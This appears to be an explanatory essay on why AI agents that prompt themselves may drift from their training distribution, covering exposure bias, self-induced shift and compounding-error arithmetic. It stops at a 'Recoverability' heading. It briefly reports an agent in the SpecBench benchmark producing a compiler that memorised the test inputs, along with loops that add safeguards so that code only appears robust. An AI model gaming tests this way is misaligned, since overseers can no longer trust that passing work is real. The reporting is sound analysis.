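# Why AI systems that write their own next prompts drift out of their training distribution

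## What it means for an AI system to write its own next prompt

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers have used this ability to build chatbots, writing tools and, more recently, agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, such as a search, a file edit or a computer command, reads the result and continues. The harness is the software that runs the loop, executes the actions and manages what the model reads. A person normally starts an agent with a prompt, the part of the text that tells the model what to do next. The agent may then work for minutes or hours with nobody watching, and most of what it reads is its own plans and notes and the results of commands it chose to run. Some systems also write their own next prompt.

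Critics argue that the text a model writes for itself drifts away from the text it was trained on. The model then makes more mistakes, they say, and each mistake becomes part of what it reads next. They therefore expect an agent working without human supervision to do well for a while and then lose track of its task. Their claim matters for how much work people can hand over to AI systems, and for how soon anyone should expect (or fear) machines that pursue goals on their own.

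### From context to output

The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output, including its own earlier outputs. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In The a16z Show's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explains how the next token is chosen. The GPT models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model uses the context to compute a probability for each token, and the system draws one according to those probabilities. If the context is just the word "protein", nearly every token has a probability close to zero, but "synthesis" and "shake" are among the exceptions. Drawing "synthesis" makes the likely continuations about biology, while drawing "shake" makes them about the gym. The system then adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the process.

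A policy is a rule that takes a context and gives a probability for each possible next action, and a trained model is one such rule. Misra pictures it as a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. An early version of ChatGPT could read 8,000 tokens at once, so with 50,000 possible tokens its table would need 50,000 to the power of 8,000 rows, a number with more than 37,000 digits. No model can store that table, but a compressed approximation is enough because most rows are gibberish that nobody will ever type and most entries are close to zero. Training fits this approximation to the contexts in the training data. Those contexts and their frequencies make up the training distribution, and the model has to extrapolate outside it.

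Language models can extrapolate surprisingly well. In 2020 Misra wanted GPT-3 to translate questions about cricket statistics into a query language he had just invented, which therefore could not have appeared in the model's training data. With no examples in the context, the model gave the language's tokens very low probabilities and favored an answer in English. Each worked example he added raised those probabilities, and by the time he posed a new question, the correct tokens had probabilities of almost 100 percent. A model can therefore handle unfamiliar material if the context holds good evidence about what to do. But good and bad evidence reach the model through the same context, so a false statement there, including one the model wrote ten minutes earlier, can also shift the probabilities.

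Developers usually train a model in three stages, each with its own training distribution. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by humans. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, it learns to imitate worked examples of good answers and well-executed tasks. These examples tend to be tidy, because whoever prepares them seldom gets lost partway through. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself. *Knowing When to Stop* (Li, 2026) describes this process as running many trajectories, scoring the outcomes and updating the model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A trajectory is the whole sequence of contexts and actions in one run, so at this stage the model trains on contexts that contain its own earlier outputs, including its mistakes.

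### Three loops

Suppose a company's software no longer builds, meaning that the automatic process that turns source code into a working program halts with an error. An engineer tells an agent to find the cause and fix it, then goes home. The agent works for 200 steps, where a step is one action and the response it gets, if any. It runs the build, reads the log, opens a file, changes a line, and runs the build again. At step 12 it writes in its notes that an outdated library causes the failure, but the real cause is a mistyped setting in the build script.

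The text loop runs inside each of those steps, as the model continues its own writing. While it writes the note at step 12, each word depends on the words before it, and nothing enters from outside. If cₜ is the context at time t and aₜ is the output, the next context is cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ.

The agent loop adds a response from the world, oₜ, so that cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ. When the agent runs the build, for example, the log it gets back comes from the compiler. A speaker in a16z's *What Is an AI Agent* paraphrases a definition from the AI company Anthropic, in which an agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, whose output returns to it and helps decide the next prompt and when to stop. Another speaker asks whether that makes every chatbot an agent. One way to tell them apart is by the source of the response, since a chatbot waits for a person to reply, while the build agent gets its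 reply from a compiler and continues.

Engineers now put a second loop around the agent loop to set the next task. Armin Ronacher's *The Coming Loop* (2026) calls it the harness loop. When the model stops and reports that it has finished, the harness decides whether the work is really done. If not, it can continue the session, inject a new message, start a fresh session with an altered context or pass the work to another machine. In the example, the agent reports at step 80 that it has finished, but the build fails when the harness runs it, so the harness sends the agent back to work.

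It matters whether a person or a model writes that message. In a simple harness, a person writes it beforehand and the loop only repeats it. A more ambitious harness uses self-prompting in the full sense, where a model looks at the state of the project and writes the next assignment, such as upgrading the library everywhere or rewriting the build script. A milder form already occurs in the agent loop, since the note at step 12 works as an instruction for step 13.

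### Open and closed loops

In control engineering, an open-loop system carries out its actions without regard to their results, like a toaster on a timer. A closed-loop system uses the results of earlier actions to choose later ones, as when a thermostat measures the room's temperature and switches the heating accordingly. The distinction also applies to work with language models. Show notes for *How to Control a Stochastic Agent with Stefano Soatto* describe "vibe coding", where a person steers the model with one request after another, as local feedback control that demands a lot of the person's attention. They describe coding from a full specification as open-loop control.

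People who apply the term "closed-loop" to AI disagree about whether it covers a model that rereads its own text. Some apply it to any system whose outputs return as inputs, which includes such a model. Others also require the system to receive some measure of how its output compares with an objective. They call a model without that measure merely autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each item from the items before it.

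The stricter usage marks a real distinction, whichever side is right about the word. A thermostat can correct its errors because its thermometer measures the room's temperature. If it received only a record of its own past commands, it would have feedback of a kind but no measurement of the temperature. The build agent's log can likewise contradict the note about the library, while rereading the note may only confirm it.

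### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the case against self-directing systems runs as follows.

1. Contexts that a system has written for itself differ from the contexts on which developers trained its model.
2. The model errs more often on contexts that differ from its training.
3. Its errors enter later contexts and lead to further errors, so that they compound.
4. The space of possible action sequences is too large for training to cover.
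5. The system cannot tell when it has left the ground that training covered.
6. Neither training nor checks during the run repair this.

Therefore the system cannot direct itself reliably for long.

By step 60, the build agent's context holds nearly fifty steps of confident work on the wrong library, a kind of document that people rarely write. When a model's own outputs cause such a difference from its training data, researchers call it self-induced shift. The agent upgrades the library, which breaks two other components, and spends the next forty steps repairing the damage. Its developers could not have tested this situation in advance, because even with only ten sensible options at each step, 200 steps allow 10 to the power of 200 different runs. At step 150 the agent may still write as confidently as it did at step 2. Its belief about the library is an unknown unknown, meaning that the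 system is wrong and has no sign that it might be.

The conclusion depends on premise 6, which usually goes unstated. Developers can train a model on its own failed runs, and a harness can restore the files to their state at step 11 when the build keeps failing. Someone who accepts the first five premises and agrees that models drift may still reject the conclusion because they think such measures are enough.

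The premises also give no numbers for "reliably" or "for long." An agent that made one fatal mistake in every 10,000 steps could satisfy premises 1 to 5 and still finish a 200-step repair about 98% of the time. An agent that made one in every 20 steps would almost never finish it.

### Who has argued this way

The argument has no single author. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long defended a version in which small error rates compound. *The fact that LLMs still require humans in the loop* (2025), from Bits and Bobs, argues that if a model is right 95 percent of the time and takes its own output as input, most of that input is junk after 14 rounds and all of it after 90. Multiplying 0.95 by itself leaves 49 percent correct after 14 rounds and 1 percent after 90. The note exempts output that a computer can check against real results, so its claim is weaker than premise 6.

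Balaji Srinivasan, a technologist and investor, and Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), discussed AI systems that prompt themselves in a July 2025 episode of The a16z Show, *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025). According to a machine-generated summary with the same title, *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025), a prompt is like a heading for a spaceship in a space with very many dimensions, and finding a worthwhile heading is a separate problem from the ship's speed. To choose its own headings, a system would have to know where its knowledge is thin. Current models cannot reliably prompt themselves into new and complex domains. In the summary, this is one reason self-replicating AI looks like a less immediate threat.

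Casado had explained his reasons more fully in an earlier interview with Nathan Labenz, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*. His rule of thumb is "distribution in, distribution out," meaning that a model reproduces the patterns of its training data, roughly by averaging over them, and grows less accurate where data is rare. He adds that the world is heavy-tailed, in that most distinct situations are rare even though most occurrences are routine. His example is an IT help desk chatbot that answers 90 percent of the tickets. Most of those are password resets, and people still have to deal with half of the distinct problems. This supports premises 2 and 4, but more as a description of the world than as a measurement of any agent.

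Casado made an important exception for "axiomatic areas" such as games and arithmetic, where he said control loops and synthetic data do work because fixed rules narrow the search. Labenz brought up evidence that bears on premise 5. Researchers at the Arc Institute had altered genes in the input to Evo, a model trained on DNA, and treated a collapse in its confidence about the following sequence as a sign that the gene was essential. In that case, the model's probabilities changed when its input was abnormal. This does not establish that a coding agent's probabilities would change in the same way after a mistaken note about a library.

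In June 2025, Srinivasan described the practical side in a few lines that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Balaji on AI*. He wrote that the AI of the day does tasks "middle-to-middle, not end-to-end", so the bottleneck moves to prompting at one end and verifying at the other. He added that this could all change if self-prompting, self-verifying and self-replicating AI got going in the physical world.

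### Engineers who write loops

A year later some programmers had stopped writing most of their prompts. Ronacher's essay opens by quoting Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying "I don't prompt Claude anymore." Cherny says he runs loops that prompt the model and work out what to do, and that his job is to write those loops. In a June 2026 post that Li reproduces, the developer Peter Steinberger told his followers that they should be designing loops that prompt their agents. Both men build such tools, and their remarks are anecdotal. Still, the practice rules out the crudest reading of the argument, that a model that prompts itself makes no progress.

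It fits better with what Srinivasan wrote. The people who design these loops still choose the goal and decide what counts as success, but they no longer write the turns in between. The division also resembles Casado's exception. Ronacher reports that loops do very well at translating code into another programming language, performance experiments, security scanning and research that leaves no lasting code. In porting, the old program defines what the new one should do, and the loop can use a benchmark in performance work to decide which attempts to discard.

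His own results are poor for code that has to last. He finds that models respond to a local failure by adding a local safeguard, and that a loop amplifies this tendency. Each round adds another small safeguard, making the program harder to understand while it appears more robust. This can happen without an outright error in any round, and a harness that checks only whether the build passes would accept all of these changes.

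Li, who writes for a16z, argues that a loop is only as good as its verifier, the test, program, model or person that checks an output before the run continues. She cites a case from the benchmark SpecBench in which an agent asked for a compiler produced 2,900 lines that memorised the test inputs. She also found that published loops often fail for people who copy them, because the tool calls that make a loop succeed on a particular codebase depend on assumptions about that codebase.

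In a small experiment of her own, Li asked Claude Code to raise a web page's score to 100 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates pages out of 100. She had built in a delay that the agent could not remove, which capped the score at about 89. The agent raised the score from 26 to 89 with the first $1.40 of computing, and the remaining $2.84 brought no further improvement. Around the fifth attempt, the agent correctly identified the delay and declared the goal impossible. But Li's loop used a second model as a judge, which was supposed to keep the agent on course, and the judge sent it back to work 14 times. The experiment used a single contrived page, so it proves little about agents in general.

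## How a model's own outputs shift the inputs it sees

Premise 1 is about self-induced shift, the difference a model's own outputs create between the contexts it was trained on and those it receives when it runs. This shift can occur even when the outside world hasn't changed, and even in a model that predicts its training data very well.

### A car that has only seen good driving

Suppose a network learns to steer by copying a good human driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly every camera image in the training data shows the road from the middle. When the network takes over, a slightly wrong steering command moves the car half a metre towards the edge, where the camera records a view that is rare in the data. The network has no example of how to get back from there, so its next command may take the car further out, where the view is even rarer.

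Pomerleau described this problem around 1990 in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. His small network, ALVINN, steered a modified Chevy van at up to 20 miles per hour after about five minutes of training on a person's driving. His software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back. Simple geometry gives the right steering for a displaced van, but no similar calculation gives the right next step for the build agent that has spent fifty steps on the wrong library.

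Driving researchers still struggle with this problem. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) write that copying human driving logs remains the dominant way to train end-to-end driving models, and that collecting more logs does not by itself solve it. More hours of good driving mostly add more views from the middle of the lane.

A car that drifts off course can sometimes recover, though. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a driving-simulator study, describes a policy trained on demonstrations that left the lane or the road, steered back and continued along its route. The demonstrations had started at most 0.25 metres and 3 degrees off course. The paper reports no success rate for these recoveries, but it proposes a test that would start the car up to 3 metres and 30 degrees off course and give it five seconds to recover.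 Premises 1 and 2 need separate arguments because the car reached unfamiliar views, as premise 1 predicts, but handled at least some of them well.

### Shifts with other causes

Pomerleau also saw a failure that looked similar but had a different cause. He had trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right, and the network had come to rely on the ditch. When it drove the other way, the ditch was on the left and the van swerved from side to side. The unfamiliar view came from the change in route, so the network would have met it however well it steered. A compiler released after training could likewise give the build agent unfamiliar inputs that its own actions didn't cause.

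We can tell the cases apart by asking whether the trouble would remain if a competent person had written the model's part of the context. The new compiler would still cause trouble, but the trouble caused by the mistaken note about the library would go away.

A long context would cause trouble even if it were a manual written by careful human authors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that models use far less context than their nominal limit because training rarely uses the later positions, the signals that mark a token's position become harder to tell apart, and the model's attention is spread over more tokens. An agent's context grows as it works, so length and self-induced shift tend to increase together, and comparing step 5 with step 150 cannot separate their effects.

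Goal drift is a change in the objective that the agent's actions serve. If the build agent abandons the repair and starts redesigning the company's test system, its goal has drifted, even if every command it runs is correct. An agent that keeps upgrading the wrong library still has its original goal. Model collapse happens when developers retrain models on model-written text, which changes the model and affects everyone who uses it afterwards. Self-induced shift doesn't change the model, and it ends when the harness starts a fresh session, unless that session includes the agent's old notes.

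### Exposure bias

Language researchers ran into the lane problem in text generation. Language models are usually trained by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word from the true words before it, even where it would have written different ones. When the model later generates text, it has to continue from its own words. In 2015 Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, because training exposes the model only to the data, never to its own predictions. They expected this to make errors accumulate quickly.

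Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) made the same diagnosis in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. One wrong word early on, they wrote, can put the model in a state it never encountered in training and did not learn to handle. Both groups worked with recurrent networks, an older design, on tasks such as image captioning and translation, and both proposed training the model on some of its own words as a remedy. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) points out that exposure bias comes from the way a model is trained, not from the model itself, so a different training method could reduce it.

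Researchers continued to disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) tried to measure it in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They showed that teacher forcing is mathematically equivalent to imitation learning, such as learning to drive by copying a driver, given a suitable measure of error. They had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 passages from their first 50 tokens to a length of up to 512. As a stand-in for the human author, they used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on the same collection of passages.

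When errors build on each other, a model does worse on its own contexts than on human ones. GPT-2 did about 61 percent worse when it always chose the most likely next token, and about 39 percent worse when it drew tokens according to its own probabilities. In one example, always choosing the most likely token produced the same sentence about a naval blockade over and over. Perplexity, the standard score for language models, was a poor predictor of this decline. Its correlation with errors on human contexts was 0.9997, but its correlation with errors on the model's own contexts was only 0.40.

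This is decent evidence that the effect exists, but poor evidence of how large it is today, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The stand-in for the human author was also a small language model, which may be unreliable at evaluating strange text. Arora and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by He and others, which found that language models can recover on their own and that exposure bias therefore matters less.

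### Adding up the error per token

We can bound the shift without watching the model run. Let P be the distribution of human text and Q the distribution of text the model generates. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text under either P or Q is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) measures how far Q departs from P. It is the average of log(P/Q) over texts drawn from P. Since the logarithm turns products into sums, the divergence for a text of n tokens splits into one term per token:

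D(P‖Q) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Each dₜ is the divergence between the human and model probabilities for token t, averaged over the human-written contexts that come before it. This is the model's excess loss at that position, the part of its prediction error that a perfect predictor would avoid. With natural logarithms, dₜ is measured in nats.

A model with an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token would be very good. On (geometric) average, it gives the real next token about 0.1 percent less probability than it should. The divergence adds up to 0.2 nats over 200 tokens and 2 nats over 2,000 tokens.

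Pinsker's inequality uses these totals to limit how much the probability of any event can differ between P and Q. The limit is the square root of D/2, which is about 0.32 at 0.2 nats. So if 5 percent of human texts of that length contained a serious blunder, at most about 37 percent of the model's texts would. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which is uninformative because no two probabilities can differ by more than that. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which is sharper for large divergences, gives 0.93 at 2 nats, which is hardly more useful. If the build agent writes 100 tokens at each of its 200 steps, it accumulates 20 nats. Its excess loss would have to be a hundred times smaller to bring that total down to 0.2.

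This bound is useful because it needs only the model's error on human-written contexts, with no assumption about how well the model performs on strange ones. But a bound too loose to be informative doesn't prove that the shift is large. The 2 nats might come from a slight preference for certain spellings, which would make the model's text look a little odd but do no damage. Estimating how many mistakes a long run produces requires a separate calculation.

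The bound also requires the system to sample tokens according to the model's own probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token, it follows a different policy, and the sum above no longer describes the text it writes. The bound is hard to apply in practice because developers cannot determine the excess loss from a test score. The score includes the unpredictability of human text, and nobody knows exactly how large that is.

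### When an action counts as evidence

Even a model with no excess loss can go wrong once it acts in the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is plays many rounds, and a model learns from the record. The record shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

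In the record, the expert chooses box 1 and box 2 equally often and always gets a prize. A perfect predictor therefore gives each box a probability of one half and, given either choice, predicts a prize with certainty. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize because it treats the choice as the expert's, but half the time it gets a frog.

The model has zero excess loss on the record, yet half of its runs end in a way that never occurs in its training data. The chain-rule bound does not account for this because the last item in the sequence comes from the world and depends on something the expert knew but the context leaves out.

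Ortega and colleagues trace the error to Bayes' rule. Write θ for the hidden fact, here the location of the prize, and a for the action. If somebody who knows θ chose a, then a is evidence about θ:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ)

If the model chose a without knowing θ, the action carries no news about it. The notation do(a) marks an action that the system itself set:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The model can still learn from what happens after it acts. But a model trained only to predict has no built-in way to distinguish its own entries in the context from other people's.

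In a longer game, the mistake can outweigh the evidence from actual outcomes. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert in their model plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing, the loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to machine 1, to a third of their previous value. But the imitator also counts its own choice as an expert's choice, which multiplies the odds by six, so they double despite the loss.

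The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the imitator counted its own choices as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. When the simulation instead treated past choices as the system's own, the system was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. These six runs only illustrate the effect, though the arithmetic behind them is exact.

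A language model can do the same with facts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in its context, the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper, because people who name a paper's author usually know who it is. The build agent's note about the library has a similar effect, since engineers tend to check a diagnosis before writing it down.

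Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when observations provide strong evidence about the hidden fact. For example, a log containing the name of the faulty setting would greatly reduce the note's influence. The effect can be large when observations are vague and the agent cannot get better ones.

### Evidence about who is writing

Douglas and colleagues add that a model's actions can also count as evidence about the author. Training data comes from people of very different ability, so a good predictor has to infer from the context what kind of person it is continuing. Suppose a model's probabilities amount to a 10 percent credence that the author of some code is careless. A careless author takes a sloppy action half the time and a careful one a tenth of the time. Then the model itself does something sloppy, such as changing a setting without running the build. Bayes' rule gives

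(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 0.36

One sloppy action raises the credence from 10 to about 36 percent, and the probability that the next action is also sloppy from 14 to 24 percent. After three sloppy actions in a row, the credence is 93 percent. This happens because the model has learned from its training data that sloppy work tends to follow sloppy work, and it doesn't require the model to hold opinions about itself.

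The same mechanism can make an agent too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its developers then ask it to play like a winner. Two thirds of the winners in the data opened with a heart, because only a quarter of the random players who opened with a diamond went on to play two more. So the model opens with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would win every time it opened with a diamond, because it would then play two more. Douglas and colleagues call this fault predictor-policy incoherence, and it leads agents to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row.

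Neither problem is a failure to predict the data, so Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model or more data of the same kind will not fix them, but that training on the model's own runs can. They built a padlock game with 15 switches, in which the last five positions of the code change from game to game and only the experts in the training data know them. The model learned to expect the lock to open once it had set those switches, even though it was guessing. After further training on its own attempts, a measure of this false expectation fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of finding the code rose only from 16 to 17 percent, because the training could not supply the missing positions. The experiments used small models and simple games, so they show that the effect exists but not how much it matters for a large language model at work.

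### The perfect imitator

One objection to premise 1 is that all these problems shrink as imitation improves. If a model matches human text exactly, and the system samples tokens from the model's probabilities, then every term in the chain-rule sum is zero and the model's text has the same distribution as human text at any length. A speculative forum post, *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it*, accepts this for an idealised model but argues that real models have systematic inaccuracies that accumulate in the loop and may reinforce themselves once the model can detect them.

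The example of the careless author shows the ideal case. A sloppy action raises the credence that the author is careless to 36 percent, while a careful action lowers it to about 6 percent, and careful actions are much more common. Averaged over many runs, the credence stays at exactly 10 percent, but individual runs diverge. In the end, about one run in ten reads like the work of a careless author throughout, which matches the share of careless authors in the data. The imitation is perfect, but it doesn't meet the needs of an engineer who wants careful work every time.

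The balance also depends on the agent making slips at the expected rate. If an unfamiliar tool makes the agent sloppy in more than about 27 percent of its steps, the probability the model assigns to the author being careless rises towards 1, regardless of which author it was imitating at the start.

I think the objection holds in principle for a model that only continues text, and the size of the shift depends on excess loss and length.

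It is weaker for an agent, because the environment responds to the agent's actions. Ortega and colleagues note that copying the expert's behaviour exactly removes the ordinary shift, but the bias from hidden facts remains however capable the model is and however much data it has. The player in the two-box example had this bias despite being a perfect predictor.

A more basic difficulty is that imitation requires human examples, which may not exist. For the build repair, P would have to be a record of everything an engineer read, thought and typed over 200 steps, but engineers publish the fix and perhaps a bug report, and rarely the dead ends. Some agent tasks have no human version at all, such as reading forty files in a minute or carrying out instructions that another model wrote. Where no human trajectories exist, there is no P to compare with Q, and a low excess loss on ordinary human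 text does not measure how far the agent's contexts are from its training data.

This reply depends on what data exists, and developers can change that by paying engineers to record their work, including dead ends, or by training the model on its own runs. Premise 1 is therefore strongest for a model that has only been trained to imitate others. If a model has also been trained on its own mistakes, a critic has to show that the task leads to contexts which that training did not cover.

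## How small errors compound over many steps

An unfamiliar context does no harm until the model makes a mistake in it. Premise 3 holds that mistakes then lead to more mistakes. The best-known calculation behind this premise is simpler, because it assumes the model can't recover from its first mistake.

### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the outcome of one step has no effect on the next, and that a single wrong step ruins the run. The chance of getting through n steps is p multiplied by itself n times:

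success = pⁿ

To find how long a run can be at a chosen success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

This n is the horizon at success rate s.

| Success per step (p) | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 13% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 82% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 98% |

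Suppose a build agent needs 200 steps to repair a company's software. If it gets 99 percent of its steps right, it finishes about one repair in eight, and at 99.9 percent it finishes about four in five. Even at 99.9 percent, a run can last only 10 steps if it has to succeed 99 times out of 100.

The probability of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. But when errors are rare, the number of steps an agent can run with a given chance of success is inversely proportional to its error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can run ten times as long. We can't infer from this formula whether developers can keep cutting the error rate.

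### LeCun's case against autoregressive models

Yann LeCun used this arithmetic to argue against the design of today's language models. He presented the argument on March 24, 2023, at a debate announced as NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* He also summarised it in posts reproduced on a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always err"). If each token has probability e of leaving the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem, and that a solution would have to make language models non-autoregressive while keeping them fluent.

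LeCun says on a slide, quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, that the calculation assumes independent errors, and he calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *Objective-Driven AI*, a viewer's notes on a talk he gave in July 2023, outlines the redesign he has in mind, a system that would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and choose those that best meet an objective.

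LeCun applies the error rate, e, to each token rather than each step, so the same rate predicts failure much sooner. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates that half of all answers would be wrong after about 70 tokens if e were 1 percent, and after about 700 if it were 0.1 percent. At 100 tokens per step, the build agent writes 20,000 tokens. To finish 80 percent of its repairs, it could make only about one fatal error per 90,000 tokens.

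If leaving the tree means that no correct answer can follow any more, the formula doesn't need errors to be independent. The chance of staying in the tree is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eₜ is the chance that a model still in the tree leaves it at token t. This product shrinks towards zero as n grows if eₜ never drops below some fixed level above zero. But by this definition a false sentence would seldom count as leaving the tree, because the model can retract it in the next sentence. So e would be much smaller than the rate at which models make mistakes.

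If leaving the tree just means making a mistake, e is as large as LeCun's argument requires. But the argument also requires that an answer can't recover from such a mistake, and an answer can contain a mistake and still end correctly.

### Do errors behave as the formula assumes?

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

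A constant error rate is unlikely, because small changes in the context can greatly change how often a model is wrong. In the comments on a forum post, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one reader describes a casual test that asked a small version of ChatGPT where the white rook stood on a chessboard, using two prompts that described the same position. When the prompt listed the coordinates of three empty squares before the rook's, the model was wrong nine times out of ten. Without those coordinates, and with "3" spelled out as "three", it was wrong four times out of ten.

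Differences between tasks matter even more. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have an error rate of 0.1 percent per step and the other half 1.9 percent, so the average is 1 percent. Over 200 steps, the agent completes 82 percent of the easier tasks and 2 percent of the harder ones, or 42 percent overall. The formula with the average error rate predicts 13 percent. Over 1,000 steps, the agent still completes 18 percent, while the formula predicts 0.004 percent. Long runs therefore succeed far more often than the formula predicts from an average error rate, because some tasks are easy throughout. The formula can also be too optimistic if the error rate climbs during a run as mistakes pile up in the context, but only experiments can show whether that happens.

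The assumption that errors are independent contradicts premise 3, that one mistake makes the next more likely. Dependence can even raise the chance of a run with no mistakes. An agent with a 1 percent error rate makes an average of two mistakes in a 200-step run. If its mistakes come in bursts of ten, because each false belief leads to ten wrong actions, only about one run in five contains a burst, and about 82 percent of runs have no mistakes. But this holds only if the error rate counts every mistake. If it counts only mistakes made while a run is still on course, each burst counts once, and clustering makes the bad runs worse without improving the chance of a clean run.

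The sharpest replies to LeCun's argument dispute its assumption that errors are final. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* calls LeCun "trivially wrong" because "inner monologue works". A model that reasons in writing before it answers can notice a wrong result and correct it, so the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer.

Miranda suggests a simple model of this, in which a run is either on course or off course. At each step, a run that is on course leaves it with probability e, and a run that is off course returns with probability r. In the long run, the chance of being on course is

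r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the chance of being on course is 91 percent at both step 200 and step 2,000. Without recovery, it is 13 percent at step 200 and practically zero at step 2,000. Recovery has to be fairly likely to help this much. With r = 0.001, the chance of being on course at step 200 is only 19 percent. The build agent is unlikely to recover while it rereads its own notes about the library, and much more likely to recover when it opens a log that shows which setting is faulty.

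Miranda proposes testing both models on systems with a strict checker, such as Lean, which verifies mathematical proofs, but he reports no results. He argues that if the model with recovery fits better, the important difference is whether a system has a checker, and it would be wrong to conclude that autoregressive models should be abandoned.

LeCun's defenders have a better argument than the formula. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a commenter, Razied, who describes a case of self-induced shift in which a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen was captured, then continues as if it had been. Razied argues that fixing this would require a collection of corrected model mistakes many times bigger than the internet. The post's reply is that learning to correct small deviations may be enough, since the model can then stop mistakes as they begin. Another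 commenter says that the problem, like exposure bias, comes from how the model is trained, not from producing one token at a time.

Another defence in the same discussion is that the divergence between human and model text adds up token by token. The post's author accepts this but replies that improbable text can still make sense.

### When one mistake spoils the rest of the run

Robotics researchers had studied compounding errors more than a decade before LeCun's debate. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a learner copies an expert's demonstrations, the cost of its mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Let a task have T steps, each of which costs at most 1 if it goes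 wrong. Let e be the learner's average error rate in the situations that the expert gets into. Then

extra cost ≤ T²e

Until the learner first departs from what the expert would do, it encounters the same situations as the expert. The chance that it first departs at step t is therefore at most its error rate at that step, and these rates add up to Te over the whole run. After that, it may encounter situations that no demonstration covered and get every remaining step wrong, making at most T errors. Multiplying Te by T gives the bound.

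Take an average error rate of 0.001 per step and a task of 100 steps. If errors do not lead to further errors, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes in an average run. If they do, the average can reach 10, and this upper bound quadruples when the task is twice as long. The average reaches 10 only if the learner gets the first step wrong in 10 percent of runs and then gets every other step in those runs wrong too. If the chance of a first error is the same at each step, and everything after that error goes wrong, the average is about 4.9. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is about 4.7 with these figures.

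The square appears because the penalty adds up at every step, as it does when a car stays off the road for the rest of its journey. The build agent's task is scored only at the end, when the software either builds or doesn't. A run can therefore lose at most 1, and the worst-case failure rate is Te. With the same numbers, that is 10 percent, while LeCun's formula gives 9.5 percent, so his formula is close to the worst case for a pass-or-fail task.

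Arora and colleagues applied the theorem to language models, where it puts total error between Te and T²e. In their tests, GPT-2's total error grew almost quadratically with text length but stayed far below the upper limit. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely token, they measured a 61 percent penalty, which puts its total error at about 1.6 times the lower limit. For a text of 512 tokens, the upper limit is 512 times the lower one.

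### Recoverability

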